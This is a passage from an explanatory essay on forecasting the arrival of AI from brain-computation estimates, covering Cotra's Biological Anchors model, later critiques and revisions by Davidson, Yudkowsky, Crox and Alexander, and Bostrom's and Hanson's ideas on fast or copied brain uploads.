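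The rest of the gap comes from a difference in purpose. An emulation has to reproduce the chain of causes inside the brain, which may mean tracking the voltage in each part of a neuron throughout every pulse. Carlsmith estimated only how much computation it would take to do the brain's tasks. If a circuit of 30 neurons produces a steady rhythm, an emulation has to model all 30 neurons and their connections, while another program could produce the same rhythm from a single formula. Carlsmith's figure can therefore be right for AI even if an upload needs a million times more computation.

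### From running a brain to training one

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, made the most ambitious attempt to turn these figures into a date for AI. A biological anchor is a quantity taken from brains or evolution and used to guess how much computation general AI will need. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), usually known as *Biological Anchors*, estimated the cost of training a "transformative" model, one that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, describes the standard as an effect on the world at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's.

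Cotra first estimated how many FLOP it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, and then estimated when a project could afford that much computation.

Forecasters had good reasons to focus on computation. Epoch AI notes that many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had faster computers. Experiments had also found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the computation used in training and a model's performance. Computation is easy to measure, and its price has been tracked for a long time. Training one enormous model is also an unusually brute-force way to build AI, so transformative AI should arrive sooner if cleverer methods exist. Epoch AI therefore suggests treating the result as a "soft upper bound" on the date.

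Cotra started from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and raised it tenfold, to 10^16, partly because human inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times more energy than their natural counterparts in a set of comparisons. She applied the figure to each "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. A language model processes about three or four words in that time.

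Cotra then estimated the number of parameters, the numbers in a network that training adjusts. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input, and to match human speed a network might need to process anywhere from one input every ten seconds to ten inputs a second. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses.

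The cost of training also depends on how much experience the model needs. Cotra used this formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples it needs. H is the length of one example in subjective seconds, which she called the effective horizon length. She took K and α from theory and experiments with existing networks, and in one calculation she used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With P = 3 × 10^14, these values give about 6.5 × 10^14 examples, or roughly two per parameter. With F at 10^16, training takes about 6.5 × 10^30 × H FLOP.

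### The horizon multiplier

The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Astral Codex Ten gives the examples of a slot machine, whose result is known in a second, and founding a company, whose result may take ten years. If feedback takes a year instead of a second, each training example requires about 30 million times as much computation.

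Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered three ranges: short (1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, typically about 32 seconds), medium (about 17 minutes to 12 days, typically about 9 hours) and long (12 days to 32 years, typically about one year).

The case for short horizons is that people could break much valuable work into brief pieces. A model that handles customer calls can do most of its learning to produce sensible sentences without waiting for the call to end. Developers could also have people rate each step by how likely it seemed to lead to a good result, as adults praise a child for brushing its teeth long before the benefits appear. Or they could train a model to perform short steps of reasoning and chain these together into long plans.

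The case for long horizons is based on Cotra's argument that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person does. DeepMind's AlphaStar program needed 400,000 subjective years of play at the video game *StarCraft*, while a professional player trains for a few years. To make a model learn more efficiently, developers would probably need to train it to learn, a process called meta-learning. Evolution made animals good learners over many generations, each lasting months or years, so it might take months or years of experience to tell which of two models learns better.

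She tested this idea on a smaller problem. Suppose a network somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain could learn to pick up unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person, with a horizon of one hour. By the formula, training it would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $200 million at 2020 prices. That would explain why nobody had done it, since few companies would pay so much for a program that learns games.

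Real training would probably mix short and long tasks, and the overall horizon could depend heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's calculations, a fixed share of the examples has the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder has the next shortest, and so on. The overall horizon is 4.4 years if that share is 20 percent and 15 minutes if it is 80 percent.

### The lifetime, genome and evolution anchors

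Cotra also considered three ways of estimating the cost without assuming a network with as many connections as a brain. The lifetime anchor assumes that training AI takes about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. Thirty years contain about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, or roughly 10^9, so:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

This is only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, and in 2020 it would have cost around $10 million. Cotra raised the figure by a factor of 1,000 for three reasons. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had been trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text and was still far less useful than a person. Babies begin with knowledge from evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like, which a network might have to learn. And human inventions often take thousands of times more energy to make than their natural counterparts.

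The evolution anchor assumes that AI developers would have to repeat the whole search that led to the human brain. Animals have had neurons for about 600 million years, or 10^16 seconds. Cotra estimated that about 10^21 animals were alive at a typical moment and that each performed about 10^4 FLOP/s, as a small worm does:

10^16 s × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

The genome anchor bases the number of parameters on the size of the human genome, about 750 million bytes. Evolution searched among compact genomes that could grow large brains, and perhaps AI developers could search among similarly compact programs. The model would still run at 10^16 FLOP/s and would need a horizon of one to 32 years. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design such a program. She thought it was more plausible to interpret the anchor as assuming that only a small part of what a network learns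 needs long-horizon training, and that the genome's size indicates how much.

Cotra gave each anchor a wide probability distribution. She then ruled out training requirements below 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of those up to 10^27, because companies would probably have trained a transformative model already if so little compute were enough. This raised the lifetime anchor's median from about 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. The table lists her medians, with the weights that Astral Codex Ten reports.

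| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a brain up to about age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
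| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | — | 10% |

Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights for the short and long horizons and gives slightly different medians for some anchors. These differences have little effect on the middle of the distribution, which is close to the medium-horizon anchor either way.

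### When a project could afford the training

Cotra projected three trends:

- Spending. The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. The amount would then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the output of the world's largest economy. For comparison, the United States spent about 0.5 percent of its output on the Manhattan Project at its height.
- Price. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. The price would halve every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold fall.
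- Algorithms. Better methods would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because, unlike with image recognition, researchers can't measure progress towards it directly. She said she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the forecast, and it later proved much too low.

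Multiplying the computation a project can buy by the gain from better algorithms gives effective compute. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then a weighted sum over the anchors:

P(by year t) = Σ wᵢ × P(Cᵢ ≤ S(t) × R(t) × Gᵢ(t))

Here wᵢ is the weight on anchor i, and Cᵢ is the training compute that anchor predicts with 2020 methods. S is spending in dollars, R is FLOP per dollar, and Gᵢ is the gain from better algorithms since 2020.

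The table below combines the trends for the medium-horizon anchor. The last column shows the computation required, which falls as algorithms improve. The table assumes that this requirement halves every 2.5 years and that US GDP, about $21 trillion in 2020, grows by 3 percent a year.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | FLOP the budget buys | FLOP required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^33 |
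| 2035 | 6 × 10^18 | $32 billion | 2 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^32 |
| 2045 | 10^20 | $440 billion | 4.5 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

In 2025 the project falls short by a factor of about 20 million, but it can afford the training by about 2044. Cotra's overall median is later because the long-horizon and evolution anchors imply far higher costs, and because she assigned a 10 percent probability to every anchor being too low.

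The full model gives a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50 percent chance by 2052 and about a 78 percent chance by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that she had estimated a chance of about 15 percent by 2036, and that other ways of thinking about the question had not moved her far from these figures. When she released the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she called its numbers "very much in flux".

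### Why rough estimates can still give a useful date

The anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, but forecasters can still use them to estimate dates because effective compute grows exponentially. With the rates used above, spending doubles every 2 years, and FLOP per dollar and the gain from algorithms each double every 2.5 years. Together they give 1.3 doublings a year. A tenfold error in the estimate of training compute amounts to 3.3 doublings, so it moves the date by only about two and a half years, or about four years once spending reaches its limit.

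Astral Codex Ten tested this with Cotra's spreadsheet. It gave more weight to the lifetime, long-horizon and evolution anchors and none to the genome anchor, and cut the spending limit to 0.1 percent of output. It also assumed that computer prices would fall more slowly and algorithms would improve faster. These changes moved the median from 2052 to about 2065. Its later review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely have changed the forecast.

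The method also lets people who disagree with one of Cotra's assumptions change it and see how far the date moves. For example, someone who thinks transformative AI needs more training data than she assumed can raise that input. One commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* compared the method to a climate model, which combines separate estimates of the main causes of warming rather than extending a line through past temperatures. On this view, the brain supplies a reasonable starting range, which forecasters can adjust as evidence comes in.

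### Davidson's revision

Cotra's trends don't speed up when AI begins to help with research. In 2023 Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, added this possibility in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. In his model, AI does a growing share of chip design and algorithm research before it can do all of it. Effective compute then grows faster, so developers can train more capable AI, which takes over still more of the work. Investors also spend more as they see what AI can do.

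According to Astral Codex Ten, the median date moved from 2053 to 2043 after the forecast allowed for partly capable AI shortening the remaining path to human-level AI. The change didn't depend on a new brain estimate.

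## Whether brain estimates can date the arrival of AI

Davidson brought the forecast forward by ten years without changing the brain estimate behind it, which raises the question of whether such estimates help forecasters date the arrival of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who has argued about the timing of AI since the 1990s, thinks they are almost no help. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) describes forecasting AI from biology as a trick that never works. Much of the essay is an imaginary debate with Moravec and Open Philanthropy, whose replies Yudkowsky invented.

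The case against these forecasts has three premises and a conclusion. Yudkowsky doesn't number them, but each appears in his essay:

1. A machine can be intelligent without copying the brain's mechanism.
2. The cost of simulating a mechanism is not the cost of doing what the mechanism does.
3. The real cost of AI depends on algorithms that nobody knows when the forecast is made.
4. Therefore, a number taken from the brain does not fix a date for AI.

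### The comparison with energy

People disagree about whether the amount of computation the brain uses is a useful guide to how much an intelligent machine would need if it worked differently from a brain. Few dispute that such a machine is possible, just as aircraft can fly without working like birds.

Yudkowsky argues that estimates of the brain's computation can't date the arrival of AI, and he draws an analogy with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will also need about 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. People reject this inference because they know roughly how differently brains and chips use energy. They don't know how a brain uses computation, or how the first human-level AI will use it. Yudkowsky thinks that if they did, they would find the differences just as large and reject the inference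 from computation too.

One weakness of the analogy is that computation is more closely related to intelligence than energy is. Neural networks usually improve with more training computation, in the regular way that scaling laws describe, but a program doesn't improve just because its computer draws more power.

In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that the computation available for AI has historically grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour applied to it has grown by only a few. He thinks forecasters should consider both but pay most attention to computation because it has changed the most.

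Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the theory of AI alignment, objected that even a constant number of researchers keeps inventing new algorithms. She asked whether any amount of hardware would let chatbots like ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that each algorithm has a range within which more computation helps a lot, and that new algorithms matter mainly because they extend this range.

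Results from computer chess fit Xu's suggestion. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used them to estimate how cheaply someone could have won the 1995 world computer chess championship. Modern algorithms would have cut the winner's spending on computation by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware by a factor of over 1,000, so better hardware mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard. But Christiano found that old algorithms basically can't reach the 2015 standard on any amount of hardware, so by that standard the algorithms mattered more. Forecasting human-level AI is more like the 2015 case, because it concerns abilities that programs don't yet have.

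### The cost of a mechanism and the cost of its function

Forecasts based on detailed emulation are the easiest to criticise. A level 5 emulation needs 10^22 FLOP/s, which is ten million times Carlsmith's estimate for performing the brain's tasks. Anyone who expects human-level AI only once computers are that fast has confused the computing power needed to emulate a brain with the computing power needed to match its abilities. Yudkowsky accepts that uploading a particular person might require simulating the brain "neurotransmitter-by-neurotransmitter", as one of his characters puts it, but he finds it wildly implausible that intelligence in general would.

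He also thinks that even Carlsmith's kind of estimate is too high for a skilled enough designer, for several reasons:

- Neurons are slow. Most can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has time for only about 100 steps in sequence when it recognises something. It makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once. A fast computer can imitate parallel work by doing it one step at a time, but a parallel machine can't in general imitate a long sequence. A word processor running on chips that took 100 steps a second might need a billion of them, yet word processing doesn't inherently require that much computation.
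- Synapses are noisy. A transistor can do exact arithmetic directly, while a brain would need many synapses to do the same sum reliably.
- Evolution had little time to improve human intelligence. The brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows, and neurons are far older than the abilities that set humans apart.

If a good design needs less computation than a brain, the estimate for the brain is an upper limit on the computation needed to run human-level AI. But that limit applies to good designers, and forecasters need to know what actual designers will be able to do.

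Yudkowsky's example is Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which estimated the brain's computing power at 10^13 operations per second. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec expected supercomputers to reach this speed by about 2010 and strong AI to arrive at the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

Some commenters checked the book and disagreed. Moravec had written that a $10 million supercomputer would be fast enough before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Elsewhere he forecast human-level machine intelligence in 40 years, which means 2028. That is close to what the AI Futures Project now expects, and Moravec may turn out to have been more accurate than Cotra. So *Mind Children* is poor evidence that biological forecasts always fail. But it does show that the right hardware can exist long before the right program, by about 20 years on Moravec's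 own dates.

Forecasters therefore need a separate estimate of how far human designs fall short of the brain. Cotra estimated a factor of about 300, give or take a factor of ten. David Schneider-Joseph criticised this figure in a comment later highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had compared dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a computer chip with that of a brain. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with the learning algorithms of 2020, and would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. The estimate therefore contained almost no information about the state of AI at a particular time, which it was supposed to describe.

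### Algorithms nobody has invented yet

Yudkowsky says the date of human-level AI depends on three things: the computing power available, H(t); what researchers know about building minds, K(t); and the computing power they would need given that knowledge, R(K). AI becomes possible at the first time t when

H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

H rises as computers improve, and R falls as researchers learn more. At some point the two must cross, so Yudkowsky is confident that AI will arrive eventually. But forecasters have a good graph only of H. They can't measure K well, and they know almost nothing about R.

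He illustrates the problem with a joke law under which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if this were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the IQ needed today.

One past forecast shows how R can change. Yudkowsky recalls that in about 2006 someone on the internet estimated that evolution had used around 10^43 operations to produce the human brain, and concluded that AI was a long way off. Few people at the time could have foreseen that developers would instead use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors. But Yudkowsky argues that anyone could have predicted that researchers would find a method that needed less computation than repeating evolution.

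It was also hard to foresee that AI would come to depend on enormous training runs. In 2007, the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict people's film ratings, combined 107 small models. Nobody yet had a standard way of turning much more computation into much better results, so the team did not train one large model instead. Moravec, writing in 1988, had even less reason to include the computation needed for training.

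Cotra's forecast does allow for unknown algorithms, by assuming that the required computation halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky applies this assumption to the past, where it implies that algorithms became only about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. By the same assumption, a program using 2006 methods could have played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computation of DeepMind's AlphaGo, and methods from before 2017 could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice its computation. Yudkowsky doubts both, since researchers in 2006 were only starting to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers.

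His test exposes a problem with the idea of effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a new method as reducing the training computation needed for a given level of ability by some factor. If an old method needed 10^25 FLOP and a new one needs 10^24, the factor is ten. But there is no such factor if the old method stops improving before it reaches that level.

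*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes the related claim that the training efficiency of language models has improved exponentially, because some important changes, such as training on human feedback or adding images, do not save computation. Others are optimisations for a particular model and set of chips, and each eventually reaches a limit.

There is also evidence that hardware trends help predict progress in algorithms. A University of Chicago team reviewed past algorithmic advances for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* and found that researchers had needed large amounts of computation to develop and test the biggest ones. If this is right, growth in H causes some of the growth in K, and a hardware forecast already accounts for part of what Yudkowsky considers unknown.

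### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms of Cotra's forecast but still found it useful. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI in the way the forecast assumed, with one giant training run that learned the hardest human tasks by trial and error. He also thought that computation was probably not the only obstacle. Unlike a climate model, *Biological Anchors* leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter. Karnofsky concluded that it couldn't pinpoint the year in which AI would arrive but could set rough bounds on it:

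| By | What developers could afford, according to the forecast | Karnofsky's probability of transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | Enough training if tasks with quick feedback suffice | At least 10% |
| 2060 | Some of the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing | About 50% |
| 2100 | As much computation as all animals in history performed | About two-thirds |

These are his judgements, not outputs of the model. He reasoned that by 2060 researchers would have had 40 years to solve the problems that computation alone doesn't solve, such as finding suitable training data. He would have understood an estimate of 25 or 75 percent for that year, but not one far outside that range.

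His reply is a good answer to Yudkowsky's conclusion, because a number can be informative without fixing a date. Someone who had no idea whether AI would take 20 years or 500 could learn from the forecast that very large-scale training would become affordable within a lifetime.

But the bound holds only if training on that scale would work. Yudkowsky guessed that the GPT design, enlarged to the size Cotra had calculated for a human-level model, would stop improving soon after GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. In that case, even unlimited spending on this design would not produce human-level AI. His guess has not held up well because, as Astral Codex Ten observes, the scaling laws have mostly continued to hold.

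Yudkowsky grants that his imaginary opponents have a point when they object that he can't both deny that Cotra's forecast is an upper bound and insist that its dates are predictably too late. He replies that brain estimates provide very little evidence about when AI will arrive, and that he believes for other reasons that 2050 is too late.

An upper bound is also of limited use to people who have to prepare for AI, because they need to know how soon it could come. Karnofsky's 10 percent chance by 2036 was a minimum, but he had little sympathy for estimates above 50 percent. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, based on evidence about current AI systems that nobody had in 2021.

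### Checking the forecast against events

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's version of the forecast with Epoch AI's data on actual AI development. Most of his corrections also apply to Cotra's version. According to Astral Codex Ten's account, Cotra and Davidson came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, but they did not allow for longer training runs. Their big mistake was expecting algorithms to become 30 percent more efficient each year, when Epoch AI's figure was 200 percent, a tripling.

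Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition. Later research found that the apparent rate of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. The image recognition task in Hernandez and Brown's study was easy by 2020, and researchers had already found most of the simple ways to improve performance on it. Frontier language models still had much more room to improve.

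The effect on the date is large. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives Cotra's median requirement for human-level AI as 10^35 FLOP. Effective compute therefore had to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. If it grows by a factor of g each year, this takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years.

| Yearly growth | Original forecasts | Epoch AI's data |
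|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |
| Time to grow by a factor of 10^12 | 22 years | 12 years |

The 2.8 in the table is 3.6 divided by 1.3. Progress from 2020 would reach the target in about 2042 at the original rates and in about 2032 at the observed rates. Correcting only the rate for algorithms would shorten the wait from 22 years to 13, and correcting only the rate for physical computation would shorten it to 18.

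The original rate, a factor of 3.6 a year, may be too high. Crox puts the rate in Davidson's model at about 2.5, and Cotra's long-run trends also multiply to about 2.5. At that rate, the twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years, ending in 2050, Cotra's rounded median.

Constant growth rates are a simplification in either case. Davidson's model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* allows growth to speed up, but growth could also slow down. If physical computation grew by a factor of 3.6 each year for twelve years, it would increase nearly five million times, and the largest training run would use around 5 × 10^29 FLOP. Crox thought energy supplies might start to limit developers at about 10^29 FLOP, and he assumed that growth would already be slowing by then.

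Davidson's original model gave an average date of about 2040 for AI that could automate the whole economy. When Crox put newer figures into the model, the date moved to about 2030. Crox had made two changes, and Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved the date only to late 2034, though Astral Codex Ten attributes the shift to Epoch AI's numbers.

Crox also replaced the estimate of how much computation human-level AI would need. He judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. Using this figure and Davidson's estimate of how much more computation it takes to get from 1 percent automation to 100 percent, he lowered the requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. This change alone moved the date to 2032. With both changes, his central scenario reached full automation in late 2028, and the average across his faster and slower scenarios was 2030.

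About half of the improvement therefore came from replacing the brain-based requirement with a judgement about what existing AI could do. That judgement was uncertain, and Crox considered anything from 1 to 10 percent plausible.

### One bad number or a bad method

In his 2026 retrospective, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, blames the error in Cotra's forecast on a single number, her estimate of algorithmic progress. He argues that she got the difficult parts right: AI has improved mainly because developers used more computation, companies have built data centres on about the scale she predicted, and researchers can usefully measure better algorithms as a multiple of computation. He thinks her forecast would have been very close if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly. He considers this good news for forecasting, even though one bad input was enough to spoil the result.

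Cotra had warned readers about that input, and the blogger Nostalgebraist had noticed how much the forecast depended on a few uncertain trends. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, later pointed out that Cotra gave a range of values for the brain anchors but a single value for the rate of algorithmic progress. The forecast therefore looked more certain than it was, and it gave less than a 10 percent chance to the early dates that many forecasters now favour.

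A reply on the forum LessWrong argues that the method was at fault. Multiplying several rough guesses works well when each is only slightly wrong, because the errors partly cancel. If five guesses are each off by a factor of about two, the result is typically off by a factor of about five. But if one guess has no real connection to the question, the result could be off by any amount. Averaging several anchors doesn't help unless each is a sensible estimate.

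The reply's main example is the evolution anchor. More than 90 percent of its computation took place in nematodes, the group of tiny worms that includes *C. elegans*. The author sees no reason why the nervous systems of all those worms should indicate how hard it is to build a mind, and thinks that including them should have made readers suspicious of the other anchors too. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. This explains why the evolution anchor barely distorted the overall estimate, but gives no reason to trust the anchors in the middle.

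The two sides also disagree about whether AI changed in a way the forecast couldn't capture. From 2024, developers trained models to reason at length before answering, which uses more computation each time the model runs. The LessWrong reply cites an estimate that GPT-5 used about twice as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. If so, much of the progress must have come from something other than larger training runs.

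Alexander considers this change too small to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had predicted. Yudkowsky replied that it was exactly the sort of thing he had meant. His 2021 essay supports him, because he wrote there that even a modest innovation within deep learning would upset the forecast if it cut costs by more than half every two years. If efficiency really triples each year, costs halve about every seven and a half months.

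Yudkowsky also suspects that the error arose because uncertain inputs let forecasters arrive at whatever date sounds reasonable. The writer Charles Platt once joked that forecasters always expect AI in 30 years, and Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of about 2050.

Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress than the image study had found, and gave a reason for doing so. Using the study's figure unchanged would have shortened the 22-year wait only to about 18 years. The study itself was the larger source of error, and Cotra knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure algorithmic progress.

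Both explanations of the failure centre on algorithmic progress. Alexander thinks Cotra could have estimated it better, while Yudkowsky had said in advance that forecasters could not know it. It was partly predictable, since Hobbhahn, with only two more years of data, correctly guessed that it would be faster than Cotra assumed. But researchers still disagree about how fast it has been. Cotra's projections of spending and prices have been tested and held up, but her brain estimates remain untested because changing them by a few orders of magnitude moves the forecast date by only a few years.

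### Which inferences survive

None of Yudkowsky's premises undermines the claim that human-level AI will arrive no later than emulation. An emulation would copy the brain's mechanism, so it doesn't matter that other machines work differently or that better algorithms might need less computation. But the latest date this claim allows for AI depends on the forecast for emulation. Sandberg's median was 2064, and the neuroscientists' was 2125. Nearly every current forecast for AI is earlier than both, so the claim adds little to them.

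Hardware forecasts based on simulating a brain fail to predict when AI will arrive. The supercomputer El Capitan is over 1,000 times faster than Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain, 10^15 FLOP/s. If that estimate is right, computers have been fast enough to run a human-level mind for years, but no one has had the program. The estimate may still help predict how many copies of such a mind the world's computers could run once someone has built it.

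Brain-based estimates of the compute needed to train AI are still useful, but in a more limited way. In 2020 they gave people a reason to think that AI might be decades away instead of centuries, and a way to work out the consequences of their own assumptions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has said that Cotra's report was one of the main things that moved his estimate of AI's arrival from around 2050 to around 2030. He reached the earlier date by putting different numbers into her model.

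More recent forecasters have kept the model's trends but estimated the computation AI needs from sources other than the brain. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress much as Cotra did, but takes the training requirement from scaling laws for language models. Crox used the share of research tasks that AI could already automate. Such evidence barely existed in 2020, when the brain was the only available example of general intelligence. Now that forecasters can test capable AI systems directly, they have less reason to rely on the brain.

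### Passing the lifetime anchor

Existing models provide a rough test of Cotra's lifetime anchor, which is based on the assumption that AI could learn with about as much computation as a brain performs while a person grows up, or 10^24 FLOP before adjustment. Training GPT-3 took less than this. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 20 times the anchor's estimate. GPT-4 was useful for a wide range of tasks, but it could not do most people's jobs.

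Cotra's adjusted median for this anchor was 10^28 FLOP, assuming 2020 methods. By 2025 the largest training runs used more than 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms had tripled in efficiency each year since 2020, they were about 240 times as efficient by then, making these runs equivalent to at least 2 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods. By this estimate developers had passed the adjusted anchor too, but no AI system had sped up economic growth tenfold, Cotra's standard for transformative AI.

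Forecasters learned very little from this. It was evidence against the lifetime anchor, but Cotra had given that anchor only 5 percent of the weight. It also didn't help them predict what AI could do at that point. Anyone who trusted the anchor would have expected too much of GPT-4, while dismissing all comparisons with the brain would have left them with no expectation. People learned far more about GPT-4's abilities by giving it tasks.

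If effective compute kept growing 10.7 times a year from that level, it would reach Cotra's short-horizon anchor of 10^31 FLOP in late 2027 and her medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10^34 in about 2031. These dates are close to several current forecasts. But AI arriving on either date would not show that the brain estimates were right, because at that growth rate a requirement 100 times higher or lower would change each date by only about two years.

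## Faster and more numerous uploads: superhuman without changing the mind?

Whether an upload can be superhuman and still be a copy of someone depends partly on what "superhuman" means. In principle, an upload could outperform its original without any change to its mind if its operators ran it on a faster computer or ran many copies of it at once.

### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises the three ways of exceeding human intelligence that the book describes. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best on tasks they can divide up. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

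An upload on fast hardware is Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage in which he imagines an upload running 10,000 times faster than a brain. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, the fall would seem to last for hours. At a million times human speed, the upload could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

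Bostrom's earlier definitions were stricter. *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003) called a merely faster human mind "weak" superintelligence and reserved "strong" for minds that are also smarter. He pointed out that speeding up a dog's brain would not make it equivalent to a human mind, and that some kinds of intelligence might likewise be out of reach for a very fast human mind. His 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* also excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not single intellects, and nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

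An unmodified upload could therefore reach speed superintelligence if the hardware were fast enough, and a large enough group of uploads might reach collective superintelligence. Neither speed nor numbers would directly produce quality superintelligence. Bostrom argues that each form could eventually lead to the others, since a large, fast group of uploads could do the research needed to build a smarter mind. But that mind would be a new one they had built or an altered version of one of them.

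### Hanson's copied workforce

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most detailed picture of what unmodified uploads could do. He assumes that people still don't understand brains well enough to redesign them, so builders can make only a limited set of small adjustments to emulations, which he calls "ems". Most ems in his economy run at about 1,000 times human speed.

Employers train one em for a job and then copy it as often as they need. Hanson told Gizmodo that a single well-trained lawyer could become a billion good lawyers. Most work falls to "spurs", copies that start with the working day and end or retire when it finishes. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three because employers don't have to pay for an em's rest and leisure, but whatever a spur learns is usually lost.

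Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of running an em once about 1,000 people have become ems and their copies compete for jobs. He also expects the economy to double every few weeks, mainly because factories can produce new workers as quickly as they produce other machines. He says fast thinking should not increase growth much.

In Hanson's scenario, much of the workforce's ability comes from choosing whom to copy. Most wages go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, so a typical em is about as exceptional as today's Olympic champions and heads of state. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that employers would instead copy the most docile, "robot-like" people, which Hanson disputed. Either way, employers would be selecting from existing human minds, and copying an average lawyer a billion times would not make any of the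 copies a better lawyer.

### Could an average person prove a new theorem?

An upload running 1,000 times faster than a person would live through about 2.7 years in one day. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, concludes that an upload with years to solve a problem will always beat a person with one day. This is plausible for problems that the person could solve given enough time. The mathematician Andrew Wiles took about seven years to produce his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and an upload of him running at 1,000 times human speed could have done the same work in under three days.

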